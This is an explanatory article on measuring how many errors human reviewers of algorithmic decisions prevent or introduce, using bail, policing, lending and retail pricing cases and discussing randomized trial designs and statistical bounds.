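# Estimating How Many Algorithmic Errors Human Review Actually Prevents

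## What it means for a reviewer to prevent an error

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person examines what an algorithm has decided or recommended and can change it before it takes effect. Judges review bail recommendations, police officers review scores for the risk of domestic violence, and caseworkers review decisions on benefit claims. The algorithm can be a machine-learning model or a simple fixed formula. Reviewers are there mainly to stop wrong decisions from affecting people, but institutions seldom know how many they stop.

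The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, defines effective oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, define it as oversight that reliably reduces the risks a system would otherwise bring. Both definitions require comparing actual outcomes with those that would have occurred if nobody had checked, which cannot be observed.

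### One case and its four possible results

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied the use of a scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses an arrested man's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The recommendation can be cash bail, which means he must deposit money to go free, or a "signature bond", which means he need not. This is the *provisional decision*, which is what the algorithm decided or recommended before any person looked at the case. The judge then considers the case and makes the final decision, which is an *override* if it differs from the recommendation. The outcome is whether the man turns up for his court dates weeks or months later.

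Suppose the tool recommended cash bail, the judge ordered a signature bond, and the man came to every hearing and stayed out of trouble. Cash bail was unnecessary, so the provisional decision was wrong and the judge put it right. Other combinations give other results, four in all:

- Error caught: the provisional decision was wrong and the reviewer turned it into a right one. This is a *prevented error*.
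- Error missed: the provisional decision was wrong and the reviewer let it stand.
- Right decision kept: the provisional decision was right and the reviewer let it stand.
- Right decision spoiled: the provisional decision was right and the reviewer turned it into a wrong one. This is an *introduced error*.

Sorting cases this way requires a *truth standard*, the basis for judging whether a decision was right or wrong. Here it is the man's later conduct; elsewhere it might be an expert panel's verdict. The four results fit yes-or-no decisions best. A caseworker who changes the amount of a benefit can replace one wrong figure with another, which doesn't prevent an error.

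Psychologists use the same grid in signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a faint signal from noise, where the cells are called hits, misses, correct rejections and false alarms. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to people who oversee AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the overseer as someone who gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervening. The theory separates how well a reviewer tells wrong decisions from right ones and how readily she intervenes, which are easy to confuse. A reviewer who reversed every yes-or-no decision would catch every error but also make every correct decision wrong.

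### Ten thousand cases

Suppose an institution's algorithm makes 10,000 provisional yes-or-no decisions in a year. Of these, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are right. A person reviews them all, corrects 80 of the wrong ones, and wrongly reverses 98 of the right ones.

| | Reviewer lets it stand | Reviewer overrides it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional decision wrong | 120 (missed) | 80 (caught) | 200 |
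| Provisional decision right | 9,702 (kept) | 98 (spoiled) | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,822 | 178 | 10,000 |

Three quantities describe how the reviewer did.

- The *capture rate* is prevented errors divided by all wrong provisional decisions: 80 / 200 = 40%.
- The *spoiling rate* is introduced errors divided by all right provisional decisions: 98 / 9,800 = 1%.
- *Net prevented errors* are prevented errors minus introduced errors: 80 − 98 = −18.

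The reviewer catches two in five of the algorithm's errors and spoils one in a hundred of its correct decisions. The institution ends the year with 218 wrong decisions (120 missed and 98 spoiled), compared with the 200 the algorithm would have made alone. The total rises because the algorithm's correct decisions outnumber its wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a 1% spoiling rate creates more errors than the reviewer catches.

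A plain count treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the 80 caught errors would have put people in jail and the 98 spoiled decisions only delayed payments, most people would want the review, and a net count weighted by seriousness would favour it.

### What the override log leaves out

The institution in the example has only the bottom row of this table, which shows 178 overrides and 9,822 decisions that went through unchanged. If P is the number of prevented errors and I is the number of introduced errors, the log gives their sum, P + I = 178, but the question is about their difference, P − I, which the sum doesn't determine. A reviewer who caught 170 errors and spoiled 8 right decisions would have a net of +162, and one who caught 10 and spoiled 168 would have a net of −158, but both would leave a log of 178 overrides. The log also doesn't distinguish the 120 missed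 errors from the 9,702 decisions that the reviewer was right to leave alone. Without the number of missed errors, the institution cannot calculate the capture rate, even if somebody later grades every override.

In the Dane County hearings where the judge saw the tool's recommendation, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge departed from it in 232 of 948 cases. That figure measures disagreement but doesn't show who was right.

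Spain's VioGén system scores the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. Police officers may raise a score by hand, but they followed the algorithm 95 percent of the time, according to a report by the auditing group Eticas that The Markup described in *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022). According to Interior Ministry figures in New York Times reporting, reposted by the AI Incident Database, roughly 14 percent of the women whom the algorithm scored as low risk and 8 percent of those it scored as negligible risk later reported further harm. So there were probably errors to catch, though some of those scores may have been reasonable when the system produced them, since some women at low risk will still be harmed. These figures don't show how many errors the officers caught. If an officer raises a woman's score, the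 police protect her and nothing happens, the protection may have saved her, or she may never have been in danger.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether people override algorithms mostly for good reason. They studied bail decisions and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The working-paper version adds that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A log that pools the two groups does not show this difference.

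Regulators nonetheless rely on such logs. In its audit guidance *Human review*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks organisations to record each override and the reviewer's reasons. The reasons help, but they are the reviewer's own account of why she was right. The ICO also warns in the guidance that reviewers can introduce new errors. These belong in the spoiled cell of the table, and a log of reasons does not count them.

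People also disagree about what a high override rate means. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), which concerns reviews that people request after an automated decision, treats regular changes by reviewers as a possible sign of trouble in the system. Other official guidance has treated near-constant agreement as the bad sign, because it suggests that the reviewer approves decisions without checking them. Either reading could be correct in a given office, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which, since careless reviewers can also make many changes.

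### The counterfactual, in words and in symbols

The missing information is the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. Most offices have the algorithm's output on file, so they know what the other decision would have been, but not what its consequences would have been.

Statisticians write this with *potential outcomes*, and the notation of Ben-Michael and colleagues suits the bail case. The decision d is 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond. Y(d) is the outcome that would follow from decision d, and it equals 1 if the man misses court and 0 if he attends. The outcome could also be new crime instead of a missed court date. Before the judge decides, the man has two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1). The decision determines which one occurs, and nobody ever sees the other.

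Let A be the algorithm's recommendation and D the final decision. The outcome would have been Y(A) without review, and it is Y(D) with review. When the judge agrees with the tool, A and D are the same, so review does not change the outcome. When she overrides it, the court record contains Y(D) but not Y(A), and the comparison requires both.

Comparing those two outcomes would still overlook one sort of error. A man who would come to court under either decision has Y(0) = Y(1) = 0, so sparing him cash bail makes no difference to his attendance, although demanding money from him was plainly a mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this by judging every decision against Y(0), what the arrestee would do on a signature bond. Cash bail is right if he would misbehave and wrong if he wouldn't, so a decision d is right when d = Y(0). The definitions then become exact:

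- a prevented error is a case with A ≠ Y(0) and D = Y(0);
- an introduced error is a case with A = Y(0) and D ≠ Y(0).

The price is that the court learns Y(0) only for people who got a signature bond, a difficulty that researchers call *selective labels*.

The number of wrong final decisions equals the number of wrong provisional decisions, minus the errors the reviewer caught, plus those she introduced. Net prevented errors therefore equal the wrong provisional decisions minus the wrong final ones, which in the example is 200 − 218 = −18. We can calculate this net from the two totals without knowing which overrides were correct. To calculate the capture and spoiling rates, we also need to know how many decisions were wrong both before and after review.

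All of this assumes that the algorithm stays the same with or without reviewers, which may overstate the benefit of review over a longer period. The EDPS warns that organisations that rely on human checks may put off testing and repairing their systems. If so, an office without reviewers might eventually have had fewer than 200 wrong provisional decisions.

### Why governments should want the number

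In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) makes the fullest argument for testing whether human review prevents errors. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen insist on human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining the word precisely. He argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and they rarely cite evidence for it.

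The evidence Green does find is mostly discouraging. People tend to defer to automated advice even when it is wrong, and when they do override it, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. There are exceptions, such as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors. Still, he concludes that oversight rules give a false sense of security. They let an agency adopt a faulty system because a person is watching it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

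His remedy is to presume that oversight does not work and to require an agency that wants to rely on it to first produce evidence that it improves outcomes. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would run experiments on how people use it, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public would then review the agency's case, and the system would be monitored once it is running.

Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, but the laboratory experiments he proposes have limits. Their subjects don't work under the pressures of a real office, which can determine how many errors a reviewer catches. The EDPS describes Polish employment advisers who had formal authority to correct an algorithm that sorted job-seekers into categories, but who also had excessive workloads and, in some places, managers who discouraged or forbade corrections. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued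 automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many staff passed the notices along without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. An experiment with rested volunteers would not have revealed either problem. Green's call for monitoring after adoption is closer to what is needed, but his example is tracking overrides to check for racial disparities, and a record of overrides has the gaps already described. He also points out that some systems would be unjust even if reviewers caught every mistake, and counting errors can't address that objection.

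Governments have kept writing such rules since. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy, and that states such as Maryland and Texas are developing measures that include review obligations.

### Five views on how to find out

People who want to replace the assumption with a number disagree about how to estimate it, and some doubt that anyone should run experiments to do so.

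- One proposal is to withhold review from a random share of cases and compare the errors that remain with those in the reviewed cases.
- Ben-Michael and colleagues leave a human in charge of every case and randomise whether that person sees the algorithm's advice.
- A paired design has both procedures, the algorithm alone and the algorithm with a reviewer, decide every case, so that a further judge or panel need settle only the cases on which they differ.
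- Angelova and colleagues work from decisions that courts have already made, which requires no new experiment but does require assumptions about how those decisions came about.
- Opponents of experiments hold that review is a protection people are owed, and that an institution may not take it away from some of them in order to measure it.

Part of the disagreement is ethical. The rest is about whether a later event or an expert's judgement should decide what counts as an error, what can be inferred when nobody will ever see the outcome, how many correct decisions it is acceptable for reviewers to wrongly change for each error they catch, and whether 200 errors in 10,000 cases are enough for an institution to learn anything reliable.

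## The case for withholding review at random

The most direct way to learn how many errors human review prevents is to stop reviewing some cases and count the errors that result. The institution randomly assigns each case to one of two groups, called *arms*. In the review arm, a person reviews the algorithm's provisional decision as usual, while in the automatic arm that decision takes effect without review. The institution later compares the share of wrong final decisions in the two arms.

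Withholding review at random directly measures what happens to cases without review. Other methods have to infer this, for example from assumptions about how reviewers decided in the past. The trial also tests reviewers under their usual workloads, targets and managers, which the laboratory experiments that Green proposes can't do. Many institutions can't review every case anyway. If an office has reviewers for only half its cases, it loses little by choosing that half at random, unless it has a good way to identify the cases most likely to be wrong.

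### Running the trial

The institution first decides whether to randomize single cases, reviewers or whole offices. Randomizing single cases usually gives the most precise estimate from a given number of decisions, if the cases don't affect one another. Linked cases belong in the same arm. For example, if a family has three benefit claims and a caseworker reviews one of them, she may notice a mistake about the family's income that affects all three.

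The algorithm then decides every case in both arms, and the system saves each decision before a reviewer opens the file. If the system overwrites the algorithm's decision when somebody changes it, nobody can tell afterwards what the reviewer did. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, make a similar point about trials in which people decide with or without an algorithm's advice. The algorithm can also run on the cases where nobody sees its output, so researchers still know what it would have recommended. Researchers can also use the saved decisions to check the random assignment, since the algorithm should approve about the same share of cases in each arm.

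Ideally, the person affected doesn't know which arm of the trial her case is in. Someone who learns that a computer alone refused her claim may be quicker to appeal, and her appeal could correct an error that the trial is trying to count. The reviewer can't be blinded, but an expert who later judges whether the final decision was right can be. However, if the institution normally tells people that a member of staff has checked their case, and this changes what they do, a blinded trial misses that part of the effect.

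The calculation is simple. Let E be 1 if the final decision in a case is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimate is the average of E in the automatic arm minus the average of E in the review arm, which statisticians call a *difference in means*:

net prevented errors per case = (wrong decisions ÷ cases, automatic arm) − (wrong decisions ÷ cases, review arm)

Suppose the institution with 10,000 cases a year splits them evenly. On average it would find 100 wrong decisions among the 5,000 automatic cases (2.00%) and 109 among the 5,000 reviewed ones (2.18%). The difference is −0.18 percentage points, or −18 errors prevented over 10,000 cases, which is the right answer: review adds 18 errors. In any single year chance could easily reverse the sign, because there are few errors. The institution could also withhold review from only one case in ten and use the same formula, since the formula divides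 by the size of each arm. If some errors are worse than others, the analyst can replace the 1 for each error with a weight for its seriousness.

The institution should also decide before the trial starts when it will end. If there is no real difference between the arms, an analyst who checks the results five times during the trial and stops as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% test will still report one about 14% of the time. She can avoid this by looking only once, or by setting a stricter threshold for the early looks. A separate rule should end the trial if serious errors in the automatic arm exceed a number fixed beforehand. That rule will react slowly where outcomes take months to appear, as they do in bail cases, so it may need a faster signal such as successful appeals.

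### When a log is enough

Random assignment makes the two arms alike on average in everything except review, even in things nobody recorded. Any later difference between them is therefore due to review or to chance. Some institutions, however, don't need random assignment.

When an algorithm reads handwritten amounts on cheques, the correct amount is on the cheque whatever the algorithm or the clerk decides. The bank can therefore review every cheque, log the provisional and final decisions, and compare both with the correct amount. This fills in all four cells of the table (errors caught, errors missed, correct readings kept and correct readings spoiled) without leaving any cheque unreviewed.

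In the first half of a study at a German savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared bankers' advice with an AI system's without having to withhold review at random. The study used past personal loans that borrowers had already repaid or defaulted on, so the advice couldn't affect the outcomes. Each of 27 bankers judged whether to invest in ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk, and had the final say. Their final advice differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and was on average 3 percentage points less accurate, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). With so few bankers, the study can't rule out that they made the advice somewhat worse or slightly better.

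A log is not enough when the decision hides the outcome. Take a lender whose algorithm approves or refuses loans. Approval is right if the applicant would repay, and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose the lender assigns 5,000 applications to each arm and gets these results:

| Provisional decision | Automatic arm | Review arm |
|---|---|---|
| Approve (4,000 per arm) | 4,000 loans, 200 defaults | Reviewer refuses 150; 3,850 loans, 140 defaults |
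| Refuse (1,000 per arm) | No loans | Reviewer approves 50; 15 default, 35 repay |

The lender can't observe whether the 150 applicants the reviewer refused would have repaid. But based on the automatic arm, about 200 of the 4,000 applicants the algorithm approved would have defaulted if all of them had received loans, and only 140 did in the review arm. So about 60 of the 150 would have defaulted and the other 90 would have repaid, which means the refusals prevented about 60 errors and introduced about 90. The reviewer also approved 50 applicants the algorithm had refused. The lender can observe the outcomes of these loans, which show that the approvals prevented 35 errors and introduced 15. In total, the reviewer prevented about 95 errors and introduced about 105, a net of −10.

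A lender that reviewed every application would have a log of the 150 refusals but couldn't divide them into 60 and 90. The trial can divide them without anyone guessing what refused applicants would have done, but only if the lender saved the provisional decision in both arms. It still doesn't give the capture rate, because some of the 950 people whom both the algorithm and the reviewer refused would have repaid, and neither arm shows how many. The method also assumes that the reviewer only approves or refuses loans. If she also changes the interest rate, she may change who defaults.

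Sometimes the decision changes the outcome instead of hiding it, as when Spanish police protect a woman because an officer raised her risk score. If officers reviewed a random half of the scores, a lower rate of violence in that half would be due to their changes, though nobody could tell which women they had saved. This comparison counts harms instead of errors, which may be more useful to a police force. However, few people would accept such a trial.

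Review can also change what other people do. In the second half of the savings bank study, Yang and colleagues gave bank customers investment advice from a randomly assigned source. Customers got the AI's advice, advice that a banker had produced with the AI, or that same joint advice labelled as a banker's alone. Among the 130 customers analysed, those who knew that a banker had worked with the AI were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than those who got it from the AI alone. On four of the ten loans, these two groups got identical advice, but customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker was involved and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. A log of provisional and final advice would show no difference on those four loans.

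### What field experiments have found

Companies have run trials very close to the direct experiment, mostly to see whether their staff's overrides make money. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with an American car parts retailer for *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The retailer's algorithm chose poorly selling products to remove from shelves, and merchants could overrule it. They did so more than half the time, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account of the experiment from George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer. For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, across more than 30,000 products.

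The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The algorithm had no sales history for these products, while merchants could ask suppliers what car dealers were buying. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are older. The experiment tests review in the full sense because the lottery decided whether a merchant's override took effect.

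*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger experiments of the same kind at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country, and managers who know the fashion trade can override it. They choose one discount for all countries, so they ignore differences in demand that the algorithm takes into account. The first experiment covered 32,000 products and only those overrides that a company measure predicted would do badly, and blocking them raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue fell and profits did not change significantly. Overrides that the measure predicted would do well raised profits.

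At Zalando, the average effect of overrides was near zero because some helped and others hurt, and the retailer could tell them apart in advance, at least roughly. A net effect near zero therefore does not necessarily mean that reviewers are useless. A public agency that ran a similar trial would want to record each case's type as well as its trial arm.

The stage at which people step in may also matter. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, rather than the decisions that came out. Profitability rose by 4.92% compared with automation alone. Their web appendix lists 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The trial compared human involvement with none, but it doesn't measure review because the merchants acted before the algorithm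 had made a provisional decision.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) compared the effects of giving lenders more or less discretion. It studied 428 companies that sell goods on credit and use a machine-generated score and credit limit for each customer. In late 2018, a randomly chosen half got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the limit. The researchers randomized by parent company, and neither group knew about the experiment. Afterward, lending in the treatment group deviated from the machine's limits 18% more than in the control group.

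The slider made companies' lending less risky overall, but the gain came only from customers about whom little was public, namely private firms without published accounts or a social media presence. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, the slider made lending riskier but increased sales. The control group could already depart from the machine's limits to some extent, so the trial can't show what would happen without any human judgement. The software didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. Saving every provisional and final decision avoids this problem.

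In the largest experiment that randomly assigned credit decisions, humans made decisions in place of the machine. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a big American car lender that assigned each application to an automated system or to human underwriters with equal probability. In their conference slides, they report about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans. Profit on the machine's loans was 2.7 percentage points higher than the underwriters' 26.4%, a relative improvement of 10.2%, and the default rate was 6.8% lower. The machine and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones.

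The underwriters worked from the application rather than reviewing the machine's decisions, so results like these don't show that human review is harmful. Some of the underwriters' losses also seem to come from incentives that a reviewer might not have. They funded unusually many risky loans just below the cutoff for stricter terms, perhaps to win the business. A reviewer who started from the machine's decision might do better than these underwriters, or might simply approve it. The profit and default figures also cover only applications that became loans, so they leave out good borrowers whom the machine or the underwriters turned away.

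### When one case affects the next

The difference in means is reliable only if the way a reviewer handles one case doesn't depend on which arm the other cases are in. That is doubtful, because reviewers adapt to their workload. If half the cases go to the automatic arm and the same reviewers handle the rest, they have twice as long per case. They may then catch more errors than they would if they reviewed every case, and the trial would overstate what full review achieves. The institution can avoid this by moving some reviewers to other work so that the rest keep their normal load.

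In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) analyse this kind of interference in trials that show a judge an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and hide it in others. They define a judge's responsiveness as the chance that she follows the recommendation when she would have decided differently without it. Depending on the model, responsiveness rises as she sees recommendations more often, falls as she gets more high-risk warnings, or falls as she sees the algorithm make more mistakes.

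Suppose a decision-maker's responsiveness to an algorithm is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share of past cases in which she saw a recommendation. Suppose also that always following the algorithm would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points. If she sees a recommendation in every case, her responsiveness reaches 0.7 and detention rises by 7 points. In a trial that randomizes individual cases, she sees a recommendation in only half of them, so her responsiveness settles at 0.5 and the measured effect is 5 points. The trial therefore underestimates the effect of a full rollout. If too many warnings make her stop listening, the trial instead overestimates the effect, because it gives her fewer warnings than a full rollout would.

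Raji and Liu propose randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges see the recommendation every time and others never do. In their simulations based on the Dane County bail data, changing how often judges saw the recommendation changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. They assumed these patterns of judges' behaviour rather than observing them, so the simulations show only how large the problem could be. The problem takes a different form when an institution withholds review, because a reviewer sees the algorithm's decision in every case that reaches her. Withholding review changes how many cases she gets, not the share that come with a recommendation.

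Wang and Baiocchi go further and try to measure how people change. They separate four effects of an algorithm's advice at a given point in a trial:

- The *global effect* compares people who have had the advice all along with people who have never had it.
- The *immediate effect* compares people who are getting the advice for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The *habituation effect* compares people who have had the advice all along with people who are getting it for the first time.
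- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the advice with people who have never had it. If it is negative, relying on the algorithm has made them worse at deciding alone.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Advice that helps at first may therefore do harm later, if people stop questioning it.

To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered on-and-off design, which they call a stepped double wedge. It randomly assigns some decision-makers to have the advice throughout and some never to have it. The rest either start without it and get it later or start with it and lose it later, at different times. In any period after the first, the trial contains people who have just started getting the advice, people who have just stopped, and people whose situation has never changed.

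An institution could adapt the staggered starts to test review. It would draw lots to decide which offices begin review at once, which begin after three, six or nine months, and which few go without it. In the sixth month, it could compare what reviewers catch in offices that have just begun with what they catch in offices that began at the start, where the work is now routine. The staggered stops are harder to adapt because nobody decides the cases unaided after review ends, so there is no skill to measure.

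Ignoring habituation can matter a good deal. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people become more inclined to agree with the algorithm the more they use it. A long trial that draws lots for single decisions then misses the global effect by

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of decisions made with the advice, μ is the chance that the algorithm is right, and β is how much habituation raises the chance of agreeing with it. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the trial understates the gain in correct decisions by 8 percentage points. When people instead grow tired of a mostly accurate algorithm's mistakes and start to ignore it, the trial overstates the gain.

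Few researchers look for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance and found that 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lingered after the advice stopped. Three quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used invented cases, so participants may not have had time to form habits.

The staggered design needs many decision-makers, however, because only some of them contribute to the estimate of the global effect in each period. In simulations where agreement with the algorithm grew over time, it outperformed randomizing individual decisions only when there were more than about 830 decision-makers for β = 0.1, or about 175 for β = 0.2. The median trial in the review had 89. When decision-makers are few, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler trial that keeps each person in one arm throughout. This trial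 cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation, but it can estimate the global effect without the bias from mixing both conditions in one person's work.

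## The case for randomising the algorithm's advice instead

Withholding review at random means letting some of an algorithm's decisions take effect unchecked, and in many fields the law does not allow it. In Colorado, for example, social workers must investigate a clear allegation of child sexual abuse, even if the family has no history that would produce a high risk score. Researchers in such fields instead propose having a person decide every case and randomising only whether that person sees the algorithm's recommendation first. The researchers save the recommendation whether or not it is shown.

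Ben-Michael and colleagues developed the statistics for this design and applied them to the Dane County bail hearings. They compare decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the tool's recommendation, and by the tool alone. The number of errors that review prevents is the number the tool makes alone minus the number the judge makes with the tool. But the experiment has no arm in which the tool decides alone, which limits what it can show about review.

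### What the design assumes

The method rests on three assumptions:

- *Unconfounded assignment*: whether the judge sees the recommendation is unrelated to what it is, how she would decide, or how the arrestee would behave, once the analyst accounts for recorded characteristics.
- *Overlap*: every kind of case has some chance of landing in either arm.
- *Single-blinding*: the recommendation affects the arrestee's conduct only through the judge's decision.

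A lottery guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what people say in the courtroom. In Dane County, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer saw the score whenever the judge did, according to Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the trial's final report. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing there at which the official said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". An arrestee who hears this might behave differently afterwards, although it's hard to see why the effect would be large.

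The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't change how the judge decides the next, a form of interference that Raji and Liu warn about. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only first arrests to make this assumption more credible. Imai and colleagues (2023), who analysed the trial earlier, looked for such interference and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

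### How the trial compares two unknown error rates

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision against what the arrestee would do on a signature bond. Suppose the outcome of interest is a new crime. A *false negative* is then a signature bond for someone who commits one, and a *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The *risk* of a way of deciding is

R = (share of cases that are false negatives) + ℓ × (share that are false positives)

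where ℓ is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. If ℓ = 1, R is simply the share of wrong decisions.

Nobody can calculate R for the judge in either arm, because nobody sees how the people on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But the trial does give the difference in R between the arms. Suppose each arm has 1,000 arrestees, with these invented results:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
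|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 170 | 160 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (true negative) | 530 | 520 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Because of the lottery, both arms contain on average the same number of people, N, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of their cases is a true negative if they got a signature bond and a false positive if they got cash bail. So there are N − 530 false positives when the score is hidden and N − 520 when it is shown. We don't know N, but it cancels when we subtract, so showing the score adds 10 false positives. It also removes 10 false negatives, so if the two errors are equally bad, showing the score doesn't change the total harm. If a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative, showing the score increases it.

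The analyst gives each case a value of 1 for a signature bond followed by a new crime, −ℓ for a signature bond followed by no new crime, and 0 for cash bail. The difference in risk is the average value when the score is shown minus the average when it is hidden.

### Why the algorithm alone gives only a range

That calculation doesn't work for the tool alone, because the tool never decided a case. Ben-Michael and colleagues can still learn something by looking at where the judge and the tool differed. The trial's interim data contain 1,891 cases, which an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues breaks down as follows:

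| Tool recommended | Judge decided | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

In the arm where the judge saw the score, she was more lenient than the tool in 162 cases and harsher in 70. The 162 people got signature bonds, so the court learned how they behaved, and an analyst can count each override as an error prevented or introduced. The analyst can't do this for the 70 who got cash bail.

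Suppose 50 of the 162 went on to commit a new crime. The lenient overrides then prevented 112 errors and introduced 50, a net of +62. The net for the 70 harsh overrides could be anywhere from −70, if they all introduced errors, to +70, if they all prevented them. The net for all 232 overrides therefore lies between −8 and +132.

The other arm can narrow this range. Suppose that 110 of the 613 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond got one and committed a new crime. Suppose also that 115 people did so in an equally large group from the arm with the score hidden. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average, so at least 115 people in the first group would have offended on a signature bond. Only 110 of them got one and offended, so at least 5 of the 70 people whom the judge treated harshly would have offended too. The bottom of the range rises from −8 to +2. With numbers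 this small, a difference of 5 could easily be chance, so a real analysis also has to add a margin of error at each end.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that their range is the shortest possible without further assumptions. Let A = 0 mean that the tool recommends a signature bond. The width of the range for the difference in risk is

(1 + ℓ) × [Pr(A = 0) − max Pr(A = 0, signature bond, new crime) − max Pr(A = 0, signature bond, no new crime)]

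where each "max" takes the larger value from the two arms. (The full version does this separately for each kind of case and averages the results.) The width is never more than 1 + ℓ times the share of cases in which the judge is harsher than the tool. In the arm with the score shown, that share is 70 out of 948, or 7.4%, so with ℓ = 1 the range is at most about 15 percentage points wide, before allowing for chance.

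The range is therefore narrow when reviewers rarely impose the harsher decision against the algorithm's recommendation, and it shrinks to a single number if they never do. An agency whose reviewers may cancel a penalty but not add one could learn its net prevented errors exactly if it sees how people behave when it cancels their penalties. Like the lender that withheld review at random, it still wouldn't know its capture rate.

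The range can also be too wide to help. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues applied the method in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to 3,521 offenders in Pennsylvania, where judges had decided without seeing the algorithm's prediction. In 27% of cases, the judge had incarcerated someone the algorithm predicted would not be rearrested. Every range included zero, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the judges or the algorithm made fewer errors.

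### What happened in Dane County

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The interim data cover first arrests only, about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the decisions of a single judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method rather than as the trial's final findings.

The judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases when she couldn't see its recommendation and in 24% when she could. So the recommendation influenced her, but it didn't make her decisions significantly more accurate. The lack of a significant improvement is weak evidence against a moderate benefit, because Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would detect a five-percentage-point change in the error rate only 30% of the time, and a ten-point change 82% of the time.

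The comparison with the tool alone gave a clearer result for needless cash bail, which would have been substantially more common if the judge had followed the tool in every case. The override counts help explain why this holds despite the missing outcomes. The judge who saw the score spared 162 people the cash bail that the tool recommended and imposed it on 70 for whom the tool did not recommend it. Even if none of those 70 would have committed a new crime, following the tool would have led to more needless cash bail as long as more than 70 of the 162 committed none. That is likely, since only a quarter of the arrestees in the data committed a new crime.

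Whether the judge was better overall depends on ℓ, how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. The judge deciding without the score was reliably better than the tool when ℓ was at least 1.78. For values from 0.01 up to that threshold, neither was reliably better. Results were similar when the judge had the score, which is the comparison that matters for review.

Much of the judge's advantage over the tool may have come from her being more lenient rather than from skill at telling who would offend. A rule of never requiring cash bail, which can't produce a false positive, did better than the judge deciding alone once a false positive was counted as roughly twice as bad as a false negative.

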